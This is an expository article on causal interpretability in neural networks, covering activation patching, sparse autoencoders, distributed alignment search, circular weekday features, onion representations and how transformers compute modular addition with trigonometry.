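# Non-linear and multi-layer mediators in causal interpretability: circular features and features spread across layers

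## What is a causal mediator, and why are most of them linear and confined to one layer?

Causal interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by experiment. A researcher keeps the input fixed, changes a mediator inside a trained model while it runs, and measures how the output changes. A mediator is an internal part or state of the model through which an input affects the output. Most of this work studies language models, and most of its mediators are single directions or flat subspaces within the activity of one layer. Researchers have good practical reasons for choosing such mediators, but the choice also rests on an assumption about how models store information that fails in some known cases.

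### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of d numbers, for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream, and d is usually in the hundreds or thousands. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the vector twice. Its attention heads bring in information from other positions, so that the position before a verb can receive the fact that the subject was plural. Its multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately, expanding the vector, applying a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, and shrinking it back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

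h′_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Both lines are additions, so the stream at layer ℓ is the token's starting vector plus every head and MLP output up to that point. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations, and a neuron is one coordinate of a vector. A direction is a weighted mixture of coordinates. The dot product of an activation vector with a unit-length direction gives the amount of activation along that direction. Several directions span a subspace; two span a plane.

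Inside an MLP, individual neurons are arguably natural units because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately. In the residual stream, as Barez and colleagues point out, no operation singles out the coordinate axes, so there is no particular reason to expect neuron 412 of the stream to mean anything. A researcher who looks only at neurons may miss features that lie along other directions.

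### The indirect effect

The usual measure of a mediator's importance is its indirect effect, which comes from causal statistics and which Vig and colleagues brought to language models in 2020:

IE = m(x | z = z1) − m(x | do(z = z2))

Here x is the input, z is the mediator, and m is any number computed from the output. In an ordinary run, z takes the value z1. The experimenter then sets z to another value, z2, and "do" denotes this intervention.

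Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey that sorts the whole field by the kind of mediator each study uses, illustrate this with subject–verb agreement. The prompt is "The key", and m is the probability of "is" minus the probability of "are". The experimenter runs the model on "The keys", records the activation of one neuron, then runs "The key" again with the recorded value in place of the neuron's own. Some invented numbers make the arithmetic plain. Suppose the ordinary run gives "is" a probability of 0.50 and "are" 0.05, so that m is 0.45. With the foreign value in place the two probabilities are 0.30 and 0.20, and m is 0.10. The indirect effect is 0.35. If changing the whole prompt to "The keys" would have moved m by 0.85, the neuron matters a good deal but is not the only route. (The effects of separate neurons need not add up to the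 total, since neurons interact.)

Exchanging a value between two runs in this way is called an interchange intervention, or often activation patching. The substitute can also be zero, an average over many inputs, or the old value plus noise. The choice affects which neurons the intervention identifies. A swap between "The key" and "The keys" picks out only neurons that respond to grammatical number, while setting neurons to zero picks out any that affect the output for any reason. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Setting it to zero may make "is" less likely after "dog", but this reveals little about agreement in general.

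A mediator can also be too big to be useful. Everything the model computes after a given layer depends on the full set of activations at that layer, so swapping them all gives exactly the output of the other prompt. The indirect effect is then as large as it can be, but the swap doesn't show which part of the layer matters. Finding a smaller mediator that still carries the effect requires some idea of how models represent information.

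### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as the subject being plural, a sentence being in French, or a review being favourable. The linear representation hypothesis, the most influential guess about the form features take, is that a feature is a direction in activation space. If that is right, an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions. Its dot product with a feature's direction measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a positive multiple of that direction strengthens the feature.

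The idea that features are directions goes back to word vectors, where the step from "man" to "woman" was about the same as the step from "king" to "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) notes that this pattern was less general than it seemed. One popular set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on the original test but fewer than 30% on a larger one. The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples to the strong version have accumulated, but the weak version is nearly impossible to refute because any counterexample can be counted among the features that aren't directions.

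They propose stating the claim for one model, one location, one feature and one dataset at a time. Work on the board game Othello shows why this matters. A small transformer trained on records of games seemed not to represent the board linearly, because linear classifiers could tell black pieces from white ones in its activations only 62–75% of the time. When Nanda and colleagues used linear classifiers to tell the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's, accuracy reached 99%. The representation was linear, but the earlier tests had used the wrong feature. An apparently non-linear feature may therefore be a linear one that has been badly described, which is a standing objection to every claim of a non-linear mediator.

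Classifiers of this kind, called probes, learn from labelled examples to predict a property from a layer's activations. A linear probe does so with a weighted sum. Lee and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Mueller and colleagues warn that probing produces many false positives for this reason. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the information.

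### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A stream with a few thousand coordinates has room for only a few thousand directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents far more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small networks, which stored extra features, with some interference between them, when features were rarely active.

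For example, three features can be assigned directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Each direction has a dot product of −0.5 with the other two. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and discarding the negative values gives the correct result. When the first and second are both active with strength 1, their readings are 0.5 each, half the correct value. The scheme works well only when features are rarely active together.

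Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, but it is not the only possible explanation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that features at right angles to each other also produce polysemantic neurons if they do not line up with the neuron axes. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

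The main tool built on these two hypotheses is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite the activations at one place in a model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the basic version that Mueller and colleagues describe, an encoder turns the activation vector h into a list of feature strengths f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation ĥ:

f = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)

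ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one dictionary feature, and there are usually several times as many columns as dimensions in h. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute strengths multiplied by a constant λ, which pushes most strengths to zero. Counting the active features would be more direct, but a count has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Training could also lower the penalty without making the features sparser, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns of W_d, so researchers usually fix the columns at length one.

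Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires no labels and no prior theory of what the model is doing. However, its decoder can only produce sums of directions, so the data must have that form. A standard SAE is also trained on activations from only one location in the model. Its features are only correlational until someone intervenes on them, so researchers often train the SAE first and then measure each feature's indirect effect.

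### Swapping a subspace

A researcher might theorize that a model adds numbers by keeping a separate variable for the carried 1. If so, turning that variable off should change a sum of 21 into 11. The difficulty is finding where the variable is in the activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to locate such variables.

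They explain the idea with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "p and q". The inputs p and q are 0 or 1, and the network first rotates the pair by 20 degrees:

h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network then answers "true" if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above zero, and all four of its answers are correct. Suppose we run it on p = 0, q = 1 and try to replace p with its value from another input, p = 1, q = 1. The answer should change to "true". But copying over the first neuron's value gives h1 = 0.60 and leaves h2 at 0.94, so the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and the answer is "false". One could conclude that the network has no separate variable for p.

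It has one, at an angle to the neurons. Write h_o for the activations on the original input and h_c for those on the counterfactual one, the input that supplies the new value. DAS replaces h_o with

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

where the columns of R are directions of length one at right angles to each other. Rᵀh_o and Rᵀh_c are the coordinates of the two vectors within the chosen subspace. The formula takes the difference between them and adds it to the original vector, so everything outside the subspace stays as it was. In the example R is the single direction (0.94, 0.34). The original vector, (−0.34, 0.94), has coordinate 0 along it and the counterfactual one, (0.60, 1.28), has coordinate 1. The result is (0.60, 1.28), the total is 0.08, and the network answers "true".

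In a real model, R is not known beforehand, so DAS finds it by gradient descent. It keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts R until the swaps have the effects that the hypothesised algorithm predicts. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the model's output matches the algorithm's under the same swap. IIA is best computed on input pairs not used to fit R, as in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). The main results of Geiger and colleagues are for the pairs used to fit R.

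One network was given two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the pairs matched, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS found subspaces of the network's first layer for the two equality judgements, one per pair, with an IIA of 100%, while the best assignment from a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. DAS also reached 100% on BERT, an early language model, with a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal".

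A further search on BERT showed that the subspace for entailment split almost perfectly into one part for the identity of the first word and another for the identity of the second. The swaps worked because the two words together determine the entailment, so a mediator can have perfect IIA and still be mislabeled. Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks, which had no algorithm to find. It found no alignment in small ones, but IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. Even with R restricted to rotations, the search can therefore create some of the alignment it is meant to detect.

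### The catalogue of mediators

Mueller and colleagues order mediators from coarse to fine. The number of candidate mediators largely determines how one can search for them. In the table, ℓ is the number of layers and d is the size of the activation vector.

| Mediator | Number of candidates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full layer, or the output of one MLP or attention block | About ℓ | Contains too much to interpret |
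| Neuron | About ℓ × d | Often polysemantic |
| Set of neurons | About 2 to the power ℓ × d | Far too many to test; still tied to the neuron axes |
| Attention head | ℓ × heads per layer | Several roles at once; other heads may compensate for a change |
| Direction at an angle to the neurons | Infinite | Requires training, which may find something the model does not use |
| Subspace at an angle to the neurons | Infinite | The same risk, and usually needs a hypothesis and matched pairs of inputs |
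| Non-linear mediator | No agreed way to list them | Little studied |

The best type of mediator depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues suggest using directions from an unsupervised method, such as an SAE, when a researcher has no theory of how a model performs a task. They suggest subspaces found with DAS for testing an existing theory. Whole layers or neurons may be enough for finding a place to edit.

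The last row is thin because the field has done little work on it. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) criticized the "primarily linear mediators employed in current work" in the abstract of their survey's preprint. They dropped the phrase from the published abstract, but still note in the text that most causal work uses linear representations as its units, even though non-linear probes often extract concepts more easily and non-linear methods of erasing a concept tend to beat linear ones. They also changed their example of a non-linear mediator. The preprint used the circle on which some models place the days of the week. The published section uses features that a network encodes in the length of a vector, whatever its direction, and the weekdays now appear under future work, as a multidimensional feature that current methods "cannot easily capture". The change suggests that it isn't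 obvious whether a circle counts as non-linear.

Mueller and colleagues criticize attempts to find better mediators for mostly looking for directions in the activations of a single layer or block. They propose looking for regions that span several layers, which would include the non-linear steps between them and could therefore express more complex functions. Their example is syntax, which they expect to be spread across much of a model. One could find every component with a high indirect effect on subject–verb agreement, then disturb them all while the model answers questions. If the answers hardly change, the model may be relying on shallow word associations rather than parsing the sentence. They expect such regions to make findings more general, though not necessarily easier to understand. The idea is still a proposal, and they know of no automatic method that can search over groups of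 connected components at scale.

### Why the simple mediators won

A large part of the reason is that linear mediators within one layer are easier to search for. BERT has 12 layers of 768 activations, or 9,216 neurons per token position, so it is feasible to test each neuron but not every subset. Searching for a direction or subspace instead is a smooth optimisation problem, which gradient descent handles well, and staying within one layer keeps the number of unknowns down. Even plain distributed alignment search (DAS) needed a manual search for the right number of dimensions, until *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made that number learnable too and applied the method to Alpaca, a much larger language model than BERT. Geiger and colleagues noted at the outset that their definitions don't require a rotation. Any invertible, differentiable map would work, but it would be harder to implement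 efficiently.

Linear mediators are also easy to act on. Given a direction, a researcher can add, subtract or remove it at any strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls this a "direct handle" on what a model generates, though one only as reliable as the linear hypothesis is for that feature. For a curved feature, it is unclear what "more of it" would mean.

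Using a single layer is also defensible, because whatever passes from the early layers to the late ones has to go through the residual stream in between. The residual stream at one layer, taken across all positions, therefore contains everything in transit at that depth. But a given feature may not be represented in one place there, or fully computed by then.

Simple mediators also often work, which made it reasonable to keep using them. Besides the DAS results, researchers have found single directions that switch a chat model's refusals on and off, and a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that made the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge when strengthened.

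Researchers have come to treat the successes of linear methods as a justification for assuming linearity. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They classify nearly forty works as assuming the hypothesis to justify a linear method, and six as offering counterexamples. The best-known mathematical arguments for the hypothesis cover only the last layer, just before the output, but the clearest linear features tend to appear in the middle of the network, and nobody has explained why. A study that looks only for directions will report only directions, so it cannot show whether a more flexible method would have found something better.

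There is particular reason to doubt linear, single-layer mediators in two cases. First, the values of a quantity may lie around a circle or along a curve, as the days of the week do, so the activation along any one direction gives only part of the value. Second, several layers may build a feature together (cross-layer superposition). No single layer's output then contains the feature cleanly, and a swap at one layer may change only part of it.

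## In what sense is a circular feature non-linear?

A circle is a curve, but it lies in a plane, which is a flat subspace that distributed alignment search (DAS) can swap. Whether the weekday circle counts as a non-linear mediator therefore depends on what "non-linear" means, and researchers have used the word in at least three ways. Some mean only that a feature needs several dimensions. Others mean that a vector's length and direction store separate variables. The strictest usage covers encodings in which no flat subspace isolates the variable, so only a curved map can pick it out. DAS can handle a feature that only needs several dimensions, but it should fail in the other two cases.

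### The weekdays on a heptagon

Suppose a model stores day k of the week, counting Monday as day 0, as the cosine and sine of the angle 2πk/7. The seven days then lie at the corners of a regular heptagon.

| Day | First coordinate (cosine) | Second coordinate (sine) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
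| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Along the first axis, Tuesday has the same value as Sunday, Wednesday the same as Saturday, and Thursday the same as Friday, so a researcher who treats this axis as the weekday mediator will get odd results. For example, if the prompt is about Saturday and the researcher copies in the first coordinate from a prompt about Tuesday, the vector becomes (0.62, −0.97), and the nearest corner is Sunday instead of Tuesday. Swapping both coordinates, which in DAS means giving R two columns, puts the vector on Tuesday.

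Tilting the axis removes the ties, but the swap still fails. With the axis 12.9 degrees from Monday, all seven readings differ, so a probe could identify the day from a single number. But the days now run Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday along the axis, and a swap still leaves the other coordinate unchanged. Copying Tuesday's reading into Saturday again gives a point nearest to Sunday.

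Averaging and adding also go wrong. The midpoint of Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is only 0.22 from the centre and points between Tuesday and Wednesday. With a one-dimensional feature, such as how favourable a review is, the midpoint of two values is a sensible value in between. Here it weakly represents a day that neither prompt mentioned. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), and adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which points back towards Wednesday instead of on to Friday. No single vector can be added to every day to move it one day later, but a rotation by 51.4 degrees does this. Rotation is a linear operation, though it isn't addition.

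### When is a feature irreducibly multi-dimensional?

Needing two coordinates can't be the whole criterion, since anyone can write two unrelated features as a pair and call the pair one feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a stricter one. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a list of numbers to every input in some set, on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation R and shift c split it into two parts,

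Rf + c = (a, b)

whose joint distribution p meets at least one of these conditions:

- Separable: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)
- Mixture: p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), with 0 < w < 1

In a separable feature, such as the latitude and longitude of a place, the parts are statistically independent. In a mixture, a share w of the inputs has b fixed at zero, where δ(b) puts all its weight, and these inputs don't overlap with the rest. The breed of a dog is a mixture if each breed has its own axis and only one axis is active at a time. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

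The heptagon is not separable. If a and b were independent, every value of a would occur with every value of b, so the points would form a grid. Seven is prime, so a grid of seven points is a single line, and no line passes through all seven corners.

The mixture condition is more awkward. A line through Monday and Thursday has two corners on it and five off it, so an ideal heptagon does meet the letter of the condition, as would any finite set of points. Real activations scatter around the corners and satisfy neither condition exactly. Engels and colleagues therefore measure degrees of reducibility:

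S(f) = min I(a; b)

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

The separability index S is the smallest mutual information between the parts over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. For the ideal heptagon with equally common days, S is 1.95 bits, out of the 2.81 bits needed to identify a day. The mixture index M is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin straight band with any direction v and offset c. With ε at 0.1, the value they use, a band can hold at most two corners, so M is 2/7, or 0.29. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

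They ran these tests on 1,000 groups of sparse autoencoder directions from GPT-2 and ranked the groups by S × (1 − M). The groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century, which they had already identified by eye as circles, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Positions between the days on the weekday circle also seem to be meaningful. When a text put an event "very early" or "very late" on a given day, the activations of Mistral 7B, a larger model, moved along the circle towards the day before or the day after. A feature that also takes values between the seven days has a lower mixture index than one made up of seven isolated points.

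One weakness of the definition, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge, is that it is purely statistical. It describes how values are distributed over a body of text, so the result depends partly on the text. Two one-dimensional features that tend to occur together could remain dependent under every rotation and so look like one two-dimensional feature. Interventions are therefore needed to test whether a model treats a circle as one unit. Engels and colleagues also couldn't explain why they found so few interpretable multi-dimensional features. There may be few of them, most may have more than two dimensions, or the other high-scoring groups may be meaningful in ways nobody has recognised.

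### Storing a variable in the length of a vector

The linear representation hypothesis extends easily to irreducible features. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write the activation vector for input x as

Ψ(x) = Σ ρ_f(x) v_f(x)

with one term for each feature f present in the input. The number ρ_f measures how strongly the feature is present, and v_f is a vector of length one that can point anywhere in a subspace set aside for f. If v_f always points the same way, this is the ordinary hypothesis. For weekdays, v_f would turn as the day changes.

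Even here, then, length and direction carry different information, and the real weekday feature partly behaves this way. Engels and colleagues found that the direction of greatest variation in these groups is a kind of intensity, which also sets the circle's radius, so the shape is closer to a cone. Swapping in the circle's plane from another prompt therefore copies some of that prompt's intensity along with its day. This is presumably a small problem if the model mostly uses the angle.

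Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, describe a much stronger case of non-linearity. They trained gated recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single state vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from a set of 30. The smallest networks apparently store the symbols from every position in the same space, with a different magnitude for each position. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion" representations.

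In a two-symbol version, let A be the direction (1, 0) and B the direction (0, 1), and let the network store the first symbol at strength 1 and the second at strength 0.1. The sequence A, B becomes (1, 0.1), and B, A becomes (0.1, 1). To read out A, B, the network finds the dominant direction, outputs A, subtracts A at full strength, and is left with (0, 0.1), which is B. No subspace stores only the second symbol, because the first symbol uses both directions too. Copying the whole plane from another run would change both symbols.

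Csordás and colleagues came to this explanation after testing two linear ones. They used a version of DAS that learns a rotation and assigns each rotated dimension to at most one position, or to at most one pair of neighbouring symbols. Then they tried an edit that replaces the symbol at position j directly:

h′ = h + s_j (x̂ − x)

Here x and x̂ are learned vectors for the old and new symbols. The scale s_j depends on the position, mainly through an exponential term. The table gives the share of edits that produced the intended sequence.

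| Size of state vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Separate subspace for each pair of neighbours | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion edit | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The networks with 48 and 64 dimensions repeat at least 95% of sequences correctly, yet swapping flat subspaces almost never works on them. The swapping method, DAS, doesn't seem to be at fault, since it succeeded on equally small networks trained without their own outputs as input. Feeding the outputs back in matters because the network uses them to determine which symbol to remove next. Probes for decoding the whole sequence at once, including a non-linear one, failed.

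The onion edit in the last row also works on the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't identify the code. The case for an onion code in the small networks depends on the failure of the linear edits. The small networks probably use the onion code because it takes less space. It needs only 30 directions, whereas separate directions for 30 symbols in each of nine positions would come to 270.

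This doesn't show that language models use onion representations. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, and the pure onion solution disappeared as the networks grew. They point out that a large language model also has to fit an enormous number of features into a fairly small residual stream. That is a reason to look for onion representations in language models, but they suit a narrow use, storing data that a network reads back in a fixed order.

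### Codes that only a curved map can isolate

The map that separates the layers of an onion is not linear, because it has to identify the larger symbols before it can recover the smaller ones. But a code can need a curved map without using length in this way. Suppose a network stores two variables z and w as the pair

(z, w + z²)

Suppose a vector encodes two variables, z and w, as (z, w + z²). With z = 1 and w = 0, the vector is (1, 1). To set z to 3 and leave w alone, an experimenter might replace the first coordinate, which gives (3, 1). But any later step that recovers w by subtracting z² will then get 1 − 9 = −8 instead of 0. The correct vector is (3, 9). Swapping in both coordinates from another input doesn't help either, since it replaces w too. The map (x, y) → (x, y − x²) turns the vector back into z and w, and z can then be swapped on its own.

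The weekday heptagon needs no such map as long as its plane encodes only the weekday. For an intervention, the shape of the curve matters less than whether the linear subspace containing it also encodes something the experimenter wants to preserve.

### The disagreement over names

The literature is inconsistent about whether circular features count as non-linear. Mueller and colleagues used the weekday circle as their example of a non-linear mediator, but hedged by referring to features represented "non-linearly and/or using multiple dimensions". Lee and colleagues still list circles among the counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis, along with onion representations and the spirals that represent numbers in some models. Engels and colleagues first called their paper "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear" and later added "One-Dimensionally" to the title. They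 explain in a footnote that their circles are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, adopt the first of these readings, describing the circles as multi-dimensional linear features. They state that no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly. Their vocabulary is arguably more useful for causal work because it separates the features DAS can already handle from those it can't. However, it obscures the fact that any method that looks for one direction at a time fails on a circle.

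The definition that Lee and colleagues propose would not settle whether the days of the week are represented linearly, because the answer depends on how one encodes the day. They count a feature as linearly represented if weighted sums of the activations, plus constants, predict it to within a chosen error. The heptagon passes if the target is the sine and cosine of the angle, or if each day has its own weighted sum and the largest identifies the day. It fails if the target is the day's number from 0 to 6, since the best weighted sum of the two coordinates explains only about two-thirds of the variance.

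Some later results suggest, but don't show, that a truly non-linear code might exist in a pretrained model. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on an open competition with one track in which entrants tried to locate causal variables inside language models. The only team in that track made significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear projections. However, a more flexible projection may score better for other reasons, such as being easier to fit. Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, claims to have found a non-linear feature governing refusal in two chat models, but linear interventions achieved comparable scores. More generally, a sufficiently flexible map can produce an alignment that the model doesn't use.

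Li and colleagues had concluded that the Othello model represents the board non-linearly, which was right for a piece's colour but not for whose piece it is. Let m be 1 for a piece belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's piece, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Ownership is then m itself, while colour, with black as 1 and white as −1, is m × t. No weighted sum of m and t gives their product, so computing colour from them requires a non-linear function.

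### Why circles arise

Circles turn up in quite different models, which suggests that they come from something the models share. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace them to the text. They start with word embedding models, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that appear near it. Let M be a matrix whose entry for words i and j is roughly

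log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )

where P_ij is how often the two appear close together and P_i P_j is how often they would by chance. The embedding model learns the leading eigenvectors of M, the vectors that M only stretches, by a factor called the eigenvalue. A word's coordinate is its entry in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue.

Now take N words on a cycle and suppose that M_ij depends only on the distance between i and j around it. January is as close to February as June is to July. Write the entry as C(i − j), the same in both directions. Each row of M is then the row above shifted by one place, which makes M a circulant matrix. Multiplying it by a cosine wave that goes n times around the cycle gives

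Σ_j C(i − j) cos(2πnj/N) = λ_n cos(2πni/N)

λ_n = Σ_m C(m) cos(2πnm/N)

We can check this by substituting j = i − m and expanding the cosine of the difference. The sine terms cancel because C(m) = C(−m). The same steps work for a sine wave and give the same λ_n, so the eigenvectors come in sine and cosine pairs. Using the n = 1 pair as coordinates puts word i on a circle at angle 2πi/N.

An invented weekday example shows why that pair usually dominates. If C is 1 for a day with itself and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for days one, two and three apart, then λ₁ is 1.29, λ₂ is 0.48 and λ₃ is 0.36. (Subtracting the average word vector removes the constant eigenvector.) The loop is mainly a circle, but it bends out of the circle's plane because the waves that go round twice have about 61% of the amplitude of the first pair.

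Modell and colleagues saw this kind of bending, which earlier two-dimensional plots had hidden, when they replotted the weekday and month features of Mistral 7B in three dimensions. They suggest that the curve may also bend because this lets later layers compute more with weighted sums. For instance, no straight line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days in a flat heptagon, but extra dimensions make the separation possible. On either explanation, swapping only two dimensions may miss part of a real weekday feature, and the right rank has to be found by experiment.

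Karkada and colleagues found that their predictions for the months agreed well with word vectors trained on Wikipedia and with the internal activations of a large language model. They then erased all co-occurrences between months from the matrix. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words, 1,000-dimensional word vectors still put the months in a circle in the right order, leaving out May. The information remains in other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach". A handful of these was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The circle seems to reflect the time of year as a hidden variable behind much of the vocabulary. The proofs apply only to word embeddings, so the evidence for transformers is the match between the predicted and observed shapes.

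Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, prove a version of this argument for a wide range of symmetry groups, in which cyclic groups produce circles. Karkada and colleagues predict an open, rippled curve for scales that don't wrap around, such as historical years. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) applies the reasoning to numbers, but assumes the symmetry without proving that its data or task produces it.

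Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reached a similar conclusion by training a small autoencoder to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of a Wikipedia corpus. January occurred with February and December more than with August, and the months formed a circle both in the raw records and in the autoencoder's weights. A purely linear decoder explained 98% of the variance in the months. In a smaller experiment with 12 artificial features correlated in a cycle, the circle appeared only when the autoencoder had fewer than six dimensions. With more dimensions it put features in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own direction at right angles to the others. Correlations in the data therefore favour a circle, but a network with enough dimensions may not form one.

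Circles can also arise without any such correlations. Networks trained only on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) form them even when every pair of numbers is equally common. Prieto and colleagues attribute these circles to the task, which the network solves using sines and cosines. When they kept only the sine and cosine coordinates of such a network and replaced the rest with averages, accuracy fell from 100% to 94%. Removing those coordinates cut it to 3%. But a model could contain a circle inherited from word statistics without ever using it to calculate.

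## How can a network compute with a quantity stored as an angle?

A fixed rotation advances every weekday by one day, but adding two angles is harder when both depend on the input. The network then has to rotate one point by an amount set by the other, which no weighted sum of their coordinates can do. Small transformers trained on modular addition show most clearly how networks do this. Pretrained language models use similar geometry to add ordinary numbers, and at least one uses it to track its position in a line of text.

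### Addition by trigonometry

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Its input is two numbers a and b from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign, and its output is a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. They then worked out the method from the trained weights. For a whole number k, the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, supplies the sine and cosine of wa and wb. The attention and MLP layers multiply these and combine the products:

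cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights then give each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each candidate c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this last step is only a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo 113.

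Modulo 7, the numbers fall on the corners of the weekday heptagon, and 5 + 4 gives the day four days after Saturday. 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43). The cosine of the sum is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and its sine is (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. These are the coordinates of 2, or Wednesday. The candidate 2 scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62.

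### Why one frequency is not enough

A lead of 0.38 is comfortable, but it shrinks quickly as the modulus grows. Modulo 113, the right answer scores 1 and its nearest rivals 0.9985, so the network would need very large weights to make a confident choice. Switching to another frequency does not widen the gap, because 113 is prime and every frequency puts some wrong answer one step away. But it is a different wrong answer each time, so adding the scores helps. Modulo 7 there are three distinct frequencies:

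| Distance of the candidate from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Sum | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The right answer now scores 3 and every other answer −0.5.

A network can manage with far fewer than all the frequencies. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove that m randomly chosen frequencies give the right answer a lead of more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

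m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 5.2. Six frequencies therefore give a lead of more than 0.6 at least nine times in ten, against 0.0015 for one frequency. Making the modulus ten times larger adds only about two to the requirement.

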